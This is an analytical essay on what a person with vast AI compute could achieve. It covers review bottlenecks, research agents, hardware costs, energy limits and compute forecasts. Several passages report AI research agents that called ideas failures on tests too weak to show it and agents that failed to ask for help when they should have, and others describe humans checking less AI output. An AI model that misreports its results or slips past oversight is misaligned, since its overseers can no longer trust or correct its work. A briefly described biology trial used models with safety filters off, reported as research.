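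Developers used much more computing for each code change in April 2026 than in July 2025. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold over that period, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The pull requests also became larger, so the increase in their number understates the growth in code produced.

Reviewing became the hard part. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing.

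| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and didn't seem to need more bug fixes after merging AI-written code. But these measures are coarse, and miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

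### From written code to software that people use

Code that passes review still has to become a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

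Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is a little misleading, because only the first figure includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate releases for these agents because such agents can't publish releases directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30%. Even then, most of the gain was lost between writing code and releasing it.

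Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by treating AI output and human effort as ingredients that can't easily replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two ingredients must always go together in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. In the simplest version of such a model, with one stage and equal weights, final output is:

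Y = (½A^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the AI's output, H is human effort, and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.25, r is −3. The table shows how final output changes as A grows and H stays the same. For comparison, the last column uses σ = 2, as if AI could replace most of the human effort.

| Growth in AI output | Final output at elasticity 0.25 | Final output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
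| Twofold | 1.21 times | 1.46 times |
| Tenfold | 1.26 times | 4.3 times |
| Millionfold | 1.26 times | 250,000 times |

At the lower elasticity, a person who multiplies the AI's output by ten gets nearly all the benefit they can get, and multiplying it by a further 100,000 adds almost nothing. The exact ceiling means little because the real process has several stages with different weights. But any elasticity below one implies a ceiling that only more human effort or a change in what AI can do will raise.

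Releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including those run by Apple and Google. The number of new apps has grown in all four since mid-2025, though only slightly in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. A larger share of new apps now fail to attract even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who used a zettaflop machine to write ten thousand apps would still have to persuade people to try them.

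### Can agents judge their own research?

Research is harder to hand over than software development. A developer usually knows what the program should do, but part of a researcher's job is working out which experiments are worth doing and when the evidence is good enough.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and six days. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's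 results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had predicted how this part would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

More money would not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up within the first ten hours when they failed. Their papers then reported that the ideas didn't work, though the tests were too weak to show that.

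The agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts found later. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents kept adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. One reason may be that the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones. A supervisor who read the first review and told the agent to collect better data might have improved the paper more than any amount of extra compute.

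Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which solved research problems in mathematics that earlier models couldn't. However, those problems came with a precise question and a way to recognise a correct answer, and the agents in this study had neither.

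### What a model can't do for untrained hands

Some goals also require work in the physical world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other half could use both the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off.

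Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also tended to get further through each task before failing.

Part of the difficulty was manual skill. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more heavily weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, so more tokens would probably not have helped much. But the models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a better model could correct that even if users' manual skill stayed the same.

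The trial can't show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 19% of one group and 40% of the other to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

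It is even weaker evidence about newer models, which may give more accurate instructions or interpret photographs of an experiment better. It also doesn't apply to an owner who can pay a trained technician or rent a robotic laboratory. That owner wouldn't need laboratory skills, but would need money and a laboratory willing to do the work.

### How many agents can one person direct?

The people who come closest to having more agents than they can direct work at AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, when the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

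OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may have started giving agents different tasks as the models improved.

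At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI per day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16.

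A simple calculation shows how far this is from a million. Suppose that each agent works for a time T before it needs help, and that each request takes the owner a time m to deal with. The number of agents one person can keep busy is then roughly:

N = T / m

If agents need help every six hours and each request takes 15 minutes to answer, one person can direct 24 of them. For one person to direct a million agents at 15 minutes per request, each agent would have to work for 250,000 hours between requests, or more than 28 years without a break. The interval between requests would have to double about fifteen times from six hours to get that long.

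The calculation assumes that a person answers every request. It also leaves out agents that should have asked for help but didn't, as happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Can models take over specifying and reviewing?

One reply to Havoc is that the owner needn't direct a million copies personally. The head of a large company directs 100,000 people without reading their work, because managers turn broad aims into specific tasks and report the results. Better models could do the same by asking the owner a few good questions, writing the detailed instructions, reviewing each other's work and passing on only what needs the owner's decision.

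If each copy of an AI model could manage ten others, a pyramid with a million copies at the bottom would need six levels. The owner would talk to only the top ten copies, but instructions would pass through six steps to reach the bottom. If each step preserved the owner's meaning 95% of the time, only 74% of the copies at the bottom would do what the owner wanted. At 99% per step, the figure would be 94%. Human companies have the same problem, but their managers have different backgrounds and can notice each other's mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

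Programmers have begun to hand code review over to AI, but this has not yet removed the bottleneck. In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and at least 39% used it to draft comments that a person then checked. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the growing volume of code. Interviews in the same paper suggest that developers turned to AI reviewers because they had too much to review.

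Many people check less of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. Of everyone in the study, these developers most resemble the owner Hotz imagines. Only about half of their pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their earlier habits explain part of the gap.

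AI-written code may also take more effort to review properly than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

An owner who stops checking the machine's work can get through far more of it. This may be sensible for small, reversible changes with good automatic tests, and the stable quality measures in the study by He and colleagues offer some support. Sumner also had tests and AI reviewers for his translation of Bun, but he still supervised the agents closely. Without a reliable check, an owner who has stopped reading the output doesn't know whether the machine is still working toward the right goal.

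People have handed over choosing the goal less than any other step. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its recent Astra models. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still better than agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

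### Is the limit permanent?

The limits on specifying and reviewing work are changing as models improve. The share of longer tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone more than doubled in seven months, and the slowdown METR measured among developers using AI seems to have become a speed-up within about a year. Both measurements have weaknesses, but the number of agents a person can direct today shouldn't be treated as a fixed human limit.

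The limit on what a person can produce may rise a long way without disappearing. In the simple model with an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights on human effort and AI output, unlimited AI output raises the final result to 1.26 times its starting level. If human effort had a weight of only 1%, the result would rise to 4.6 times its starting level. The final result stays limited as long as people must do even a small part of the work and nothing can replace them in it. If models learn to do that part too, the elasticity rises above one and the limit disappears.

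Better models are less likely to remove the limits set by other people and by the physical world. Readers have only so many hours, so if a million owners each produced a thousand excellent novels, nearly all of them would go unread. Cells take time to grow, however good the instructions are. A medical trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner, although a better model might choose a better drug to test. An official who must approve a building or a treatment doesn't have to work at the owner's speed.

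More computing power may only partly help a person decide what they want. A model could learn someone's tastes well enough to make most choices for them, and a short conversation may be enough to start a large project. But people often find out what they want only by looking at what they've got. Someone who asks for a perfect house and receives a thousand designs still has to imagine living in them, and a faster computer doesn't speed that up.

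## How soon does large computing power become affordable to one person?

A zettaflop machine would cost about $10 billion at the prices Tiny Corp expects to charge in 2027. If chips keep getting cheaper at the pace of the past few years, the price will fall to the Hacker News thread's figure of $30 million in the early 2040s. The price of doing a given task with AI falls much faster, because better methods need less arithmetic.

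### What personal machines cost now

Tiny Corp's stated aim is to "commoditize the petaflop". Hotz's presentation *the tiny corp* points out that buyers can compare cryptocurrency-mining machines by just two numbers, their calculations per watt and per dollar. He wants people to be able to buy AI hardware the same way.

The table compares four of the company's machines, using the chip makers' peak speeds for 16-bit numbers. The 2024 price comes from Tom's Hardware, and the other prices come from two 2026 TechRadar articles, *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs* and *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*.

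| Machine | Price | GPU memory per $1,000 | Cost of a zettaflop at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tinybox, six gaming cards (2024) | $15,000 | 9.6 GB | $20 billion |
| Four gaming cards (October 2026) | $11,000 | 5.8 GB | $14 billion |
| Six workstation cards (October 2026) | $22,000 | 8.7 GB | $19 billion |
| Four data-centre chips (November 2026) | $89,000 | 8.6 GB | $17 billion |

The cheapest tinybox provided 44% more arithmetic per dollar in October 2026 than in 2024, but 39% less GPU memory per dollar. That is a bad trade for someone who wants to run language models at home, because memory usually limits the models before arithmetic does.

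The GPUs are also only part of the price, so the machine would be expensive even if they were free. tinygrad's *the new tinybox* describes a base machine with a processor, a 1,700-watt power supply and no GPUs. TechRadar's *Tinygrad refreshes Tinybox with an 'old' EPYC CPU running DDR4 RAM* lists its price as $7,000, nearly two thirds of the $11,000.

The container-sized Exabox costs $10 million and should be a better deal. According to daily.dev, it requires a refundable deposit of $100,000, and the first deliveries are expected in the second or third quarter of 2027. daily.dev also puts Tiny Corp's ten-week training run at 3 × 10^24 operations, which confirms that "Exabox" refers to about one exaflop.

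### From $10 billion to $30 million

A thousand Exaboxes would make a zettaflop and cost $10 billion. For the price to reach $30 million, it has to fall 333-fold. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a share g each year, the wait is:

years = log(333) / log(1 + g)

A common rule of thumb is that computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years. At that rate, the price of a zettaflop would fall 333-fold, to $30 million, after 8.4 doublings. That would take 17 to 21 years, reaching $30 million between 2044 and 2048.

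Recent measurements are more favourable. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips bought each quarter rose by about 49% per year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%. The table shows how long several buyers would have to wait from 2027 at these rates.

| Budget for a zettaflop | Fall needed | Years at 36% | Years at 49% | Years at 66% |
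|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 333-fold | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| $1 million | 10,000-fold | 30 | 23 | 18 |
| $10,000 | Millionfold | 45 | 35 | 27 |

The middle estimate for $30 million is about 2042, but it projects fifteen years ahead from only three years of data. Using just the first and last quarters gives growth nearer 40% per year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical rate of about 30%. At 30%, the wait is 22 years.

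Epoch AI's data also provide a check on the starting price. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that counts one operation on 16-bit numbers as 16. At that rate, the chips for a 16-bit zettaflop would cost $11.4 billion, excluding servers, cables and a building. Tiny Corp's figure of $10 billion for complete machines is therefore ambitious but not absurd, particularly if its quoted speed is for numbers shorter than 16 bits.

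One person may not get the same improvement as a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand. Between 2024 and October 2026, the computing power per dollar of the cheapest tinybox grew by only about 16% per year. If that pace continued, the 333-fold fall would take about 40 years. But the growth rate is based on only two prices, which are too few to establish a trend, and the second comes from an unusually bad year for buyers.

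### Why home machines got more expensive in 2026

Some of the powerful hardware that one person might buy has recently become more expensive. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, launched at $8,565 in March 2025. It cost $13,250 on Nvidia's marketplace by June 2026 and $16,000 in August. Tiny Corp raised the price of its machine with four of these cards from $65,000 in May to $91,000 in October. In November, it sold its first 25 machines with AMD's MI300X data-centre chips within three days at $60,000 each, then raised the price to $89,000 for the next batch.

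A shortage of memory explains much of this. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the world's working memory for computers. AI chips need a stacked, very fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. As the manufacturers made more memory for data centres, they had less capacity left for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

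Tiny Corp charges $3,000 to raise a tinybox's ordinary memory from 32 to 128 GB, or about $31 per added gigabyte. It also charges $2,500 for a workstation card that AMD lists at $1,299, so not all of its prices reflect shortages.

New memory factories take years to build, but the industry has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. If prices stayed flat for three years and then resumed their old decline, the price of a zettaflop would fall to $30 million three years later than it otherwise would. The shortage would matter more if AI companies kept outbidding individuals for every new factory's output.

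### How much power would it need?

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule, which equals its operations per second divided by its power in watts. Nvidia's H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Enough H100s to reach a zettaflop (10^21 operations per second) would therefore draw 714 megawatts for the chips alone.

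Servers, networks and cooling also need power. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they held chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. An H100 runs at about one petaflop, so this was 1.7 zettaflops, or about 1.1 gigawatts per zettaflop. Hotz is therefore asking for more than half of the computing power that OpenAI had then.

The Hacker News thread assumed 10 megawatts per owner. Running a zettaflop on that would take a 110-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the recent rate of improvement at roughly 40% per year. If that continued, a zettaflop would need only 10 megawatts by about 2040, shortly before its price fell to $30 million. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American factories pay, the electricity would cost $7 million per year. After a little over four years, the owner would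 have spent as much on electricity as on the machine.

Chips can't keep improving in this way forever. Every operation takes energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and transistors leak some current even when idle. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the smallest plausible energy for each of these. They estimated that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, could become about 200 times more efficient than it was then. Forethought's estimate, mentioned earlier, was about a hundredfold. These improvements would reduce OpenAI's 1.1 gigawatts to about 5 and 11 megawatts respectively. A 10-megawatt zettaflop computer is therefore near the limit of what CMOS can do, unless it calculates with shorter numbers.

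A zettaflop for the home would need another kind of computer. It would still be subject to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which depends only on temperature:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If each operation erased a thousand bits at room temperature, a zettaflop machine at this limit would draw about 3 kilowatts, as much as a powerful electric kettle.

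So physics allows a zettaflop computer that runs from a household socket, but it would have to be several hundred thousand times more energy-efficient than OpenAI's data centres were in 2025. The bottom row of the table of budgets, where a zettaflop costs $10,000, assumes that someone invents such a machine. In principle, a computer that never erased information could use less energy than Landauer's limit. Researchers have built small circuits based on this idea, but none that compete with an ordinary chip.

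### The price of operations and the price of a capability

A person can rent computing power instead of buying it. An H100 rents for about $3 per hour, so a million of them, or roughly one zettaflop, would cost about $3 million per hour if anyone would rent out that many for so short a time. Hotz's ten minutes would cost about $500,000.

Buying the generated text gives a similar figure. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a price comparison by the journalist Carl Franzen, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at $25 per million tokens written. A million copies writing 40 tokens per second would cost $1,000 per second, or $600,000 for ten minutes, plus the charge for the text they read. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that Franzen describes as nearly as good, costs $3.48 per million tokens. At that price, the same output would cost about $84,000.

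These prices are for a capability, so they depend on the method as well as the hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software and algorithms often bring large speed-ups without any improvement in hardware. If chips become 1.5 times cheaper in a year and a new model needs a third of the arithmetic to do the same job, the job becomes 4.5 times cheaper.

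Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls differ widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and in some cases by far more. Its original analysis put the decline at 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold per year.

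The main reason is that the second study measured the cost of completing a whole test, while Epoch AI measured the price of each token. Reasoning models write far more text before they answer. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it writes eight times as many, the price of an answer falls by only a fifth. The price of an answer is what matters to someone with a job to get done.

Prices can also fall without any gain in efficiency, because the first company to offer a capability can charge a high price until competitors arrive. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host. They also divided out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that this left an efficiency gain of about threefold per year. That is close to two other estimates it cites and well below the fastest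 catch-up rates discussed earlier.

For Hotz's plan, the two kinds of price lead to very different waits. Running a million copies of Opus 4.7 for 2,000 hours, a normal working year, would cost $7.2 billion at list price. That price would have to fall 240-fold to reach $30 million. At 5-fold to 10-fold per year, this would take between two and a half and three and a half years, compared with about 15 for the hardware. The rates come from 2023 to 2025 and may not last, and the model would be old by then. But someone who needs Opus 4.7's abilities and doesn't need to own a zettaflop should expect a much shorter wait.

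### How far behind are the models a person can own?

A rented model can change or disappear, and its provider can refuse requests. Hotz wants a machine that its owner controls, which means running open-weight models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. That August, it had found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

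Both estimates are based on standard tests, and small models often do better on those than on unfamiliar work. The gap can be much wider on hard problems, as the failure of the Kimi K3 system in the First Proof test suggests.

The cost of staying six to twelve months behind has also risen. The gaming card in Epoch AI's study, Nvidia's RTX 5090, sold for less than $2,500 at the time. Tiny Corp briefly offered it for $8,000 in October 2026 before removing it from sale. The strongest open-weight models are free to download but have become too large to run on home computers. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1,560 GB. According to TechRadar, Apple's largest Mac Studio has 512 GB of memory and starts at $22,299, and Nvidia's DGX Station has 748 GB and costs almost $91,100. Tiny Corp's MI300X machine has 768 GB, and the company sells at most two to each customer. Two would cost $178,000 and hold 1,536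 GB, slightly less than K3's parameters need.

Tiny Corp's $30,000 machine keeps most of the model on solid-state drives. If it wrote the claimed 40 tokens per second without stopping, it would produce 1.26 billion tokens in a year. DeepSeek would charge about $4,400 for that much text, so the machine would take nearly seven years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. It could pay for itself sooner by running an agent that reads much more than it writes. Sumner's agents read about 8.5 new tokens for each one they wrote, and at that ratio DeepSeek would charge about $23,000 per year. The machine might then pay for itself in 16 months, provided that it was never idle and was as fast as Tiny Corp claims.

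Renting computing power is cheaper than owning it for most people, because few would keep a computer busy day and night. A company that serves thousands of customers can, and it can also read a model's parameters once for many conversations at the same time. The main reasons to own the hardware are privacy and control.

### Do small budgets catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that people with little compute will eventually have models nearly as good as anyone's, because each tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. The largest companies' lead in performance can therefore shrink even if their lead in compute grows every year.

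The corrected scaling law from earlier, in which reducible error is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, shows how this works. Suppose a leading company starts with the amount of compute used to train Grok 4, and a small developer starts with 1/100,000 as much. Better methods triple the efficiency of both each year. The company also uses four times as much compute each year, while the small developer's budget stays fixed and buys 49% more compute each year.

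| Year | Company's advantage in compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 times | 0.32 |
| 5 | 14 million times | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.9 billion times | 0.025 |

In ten years, the company's advantage in compute grows nearly 20,000-fold, but its advantage in predicting text shrinks by more than 90%. If the company couldn't keep quadrupling its compute for a decade, the small developer would catch up faster.

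This argument is sound for predicting text but weaker for capability, because a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability, as it did with Chinchilla and Gopher. The formula also assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of text, but leading companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning and private data, which could open new gaps while the old one closes. Finally, the example assumes that the small developer gets the better methods without having to develop them, which requires the leaders to publish them or others to rediscover them.

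A different objection is that a lead can be valuable even when both sides are very good, as with the trading strategies mentioned earlier. Someone who defends a computer network with last year's model may have to hold off an attacker who has this year's. By contrast, a model that can translate a letter or explain a blood test remains just as useful after a better one appears.

People with small budgets eventually catch up on tasks with a fixed standard, but they may never catch up in a contest. Hotz's wishes include both kinds. Searching every book and perfecting his own code have fixed standards. Proving a conjecture and writing a novel are contests, because only the first proof counts as a discovery and a new novel competes for readers with every other novel. If someone gets a capability a year late, people with more compute will already have solved the problems it makes easy.

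### Who owns the chips?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or 20 zettaflops. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around a quarter of that and Meta roughly a tenth. One zettaflop would have been a twentieth of the world's supply.

Ownership of computing power doesn't show who uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs and Google rents out much of what it owns. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the chips in operation, so much is left for smaller companies and for people who run open-weight models. But the largest buyers can take that too. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion per year for part of one xAI data centre and all of another, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as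 the most likely causes.

Export rules can also keep people from buying hardware they can afford. Tiny Corp ships its MI300X machine only to the United States and its close allies because American export rules cover the chips. Hotz said he wanted to make this kind of restriction impossible.

The share of the world's AI computing power that one person can buy also depends on how fast everyone else is buying. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, while the amount a dollar could buy grew by about 50%. The same sum therefore bought about half the share at the end of the year that it had at the beginning.

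## How reliable are forecasts extrapolated from computing power?

A forecaster can estimate the future price of a zettaflop by extending a single trend, the falling cost of chips. Predicting what AI will be able to do requires a series of assumptions: that money buys chips, chips supply compute, compute lowers a model's error, lower error raises its test scores, and higher scores mean more useful work.

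| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Money buys chips | Chip or memory prices rise, or investors stop paying |
| Chips supply compute | Chips wait for data, or nobody can supply the electricity |
| Compute lowers error | Good training text runs out |
| Lower error raises test scores | The test becomes too easy, or developers tune their models to it |
| Test scores mean useful work | Real work is messier than the test |

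Errors at different steps multiply. If a forecaster is off by a factor of two at each of the five steps, and the errors are independent, some cancel out and the total is typically off by a factor of about five. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 32. Errors in a growth rate are worse because they compound. Someone who expects compute to triple each year when it quadruples will be off by a factor of 4 after five years and 18 after ten.

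### Moravec and Kurzweil on the brain

The earliest forecasters skipped most of these steps and asked when a computer would do as many calculations per second as a human brain.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, which he thought would take a computer about 10^9 calculations per second. His estimate for the whole brain was 10^13. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

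In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed around 2020, and a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. The first tinybox, from 2024, performed 4.9 × 10^13 operations per second for each $1,000 of its price, five times what he had predicted for 2030. The hardware Kurzweil predicted is late. Per $1,000, the same machine offered about 1/400 of the computing power he had predicted for 2020, or about 1/200 after adjusting for inflation. Their forecasts differed mostly because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's.

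Computers did not reach human abilities at either of the hardware dates. A home computer with Moravec's 10^13 operations per second can run a small language model, but it can't do everything a person can. Kurzweil's date for conversation may turn out better than his date for hardware. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with a human, and they picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But Kurzweil had a longer and stricter test in mind, and GPT-4.5 runs in a data centre, not on a $1,000 computer.

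### How much computing does a brain do?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more careful estimate in 2020. For Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One was to model the brain's signals by estimating how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce the effect of each spike, an electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons through connections called synapses. Another was to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate. The other two were based on the brain's energy use and the rate at which its cells exchange information.

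| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, Moravec's estimate | 10^9 × 1,000 to 1 million | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, imitated by neural networks | 10^13 to 10^14 × 1,000 to 1 million | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 20 watts at Landauer's limit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
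| Communication | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 signals per second × 500 to 600 | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith trusted the first method most. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. The energy figure isn't a firm upper limit, because the brain's operations may not resemble a computer's arithmetic.

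These numbers matter for Hotz's plan because his "person of compute" is Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which makes a zettaflop machine equal to 50,000 brains. The same machine would equal a million brains at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, 10,000 at 10^17, and only one at 10^21.

However, a million brains' worth of chips doesn't provide even one mind without the right software. Developers now get that software by training, which takes far more compute than running the result. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. When he wrote, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times his central estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

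### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published "AI and Compute". They estimated that the training compute of the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in less than six years. They thought the trend might well continue for a while, but warned that past growth couldn't show for how long.

The 3.4-month doubling didn't continue. The last project in the chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in late 2017. It took roughly 2 × 10^23 operations to train. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 in 2020, but if the trend had held, training compute would have grown more than 500-fold by then. By the middle of 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10^31 operations, about 70,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the largest runs doubled about every eight months.

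The trend failed at the first obstacle, which was money. Researchers had increased compute quickly by moving from a couple of gaming cards to thousands of specialised chips, and the early increases cost little. At $3 per hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed, a run of 3 × 10^31 operations would cost about $70 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusually large project for its time, so ending the series there made the trend look steeper.

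### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Cotra tried to predict when "transformative" AI, in roughly Kokotajlo's sense, would become affordable to train. She estimated how many operations the training would take and how fast the largest training runs would grow, then looked for the year when the largest runs would reach that many operations.

Cotra based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the number of operations a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10^24 over thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-4's training took about twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can, so Cotra was right to assume that machines would learn less efficiently than brains and to raise the figure. Other anchors depended on whether a model would have to practise tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. The largest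 was the 10^41 operations of natural evolution.

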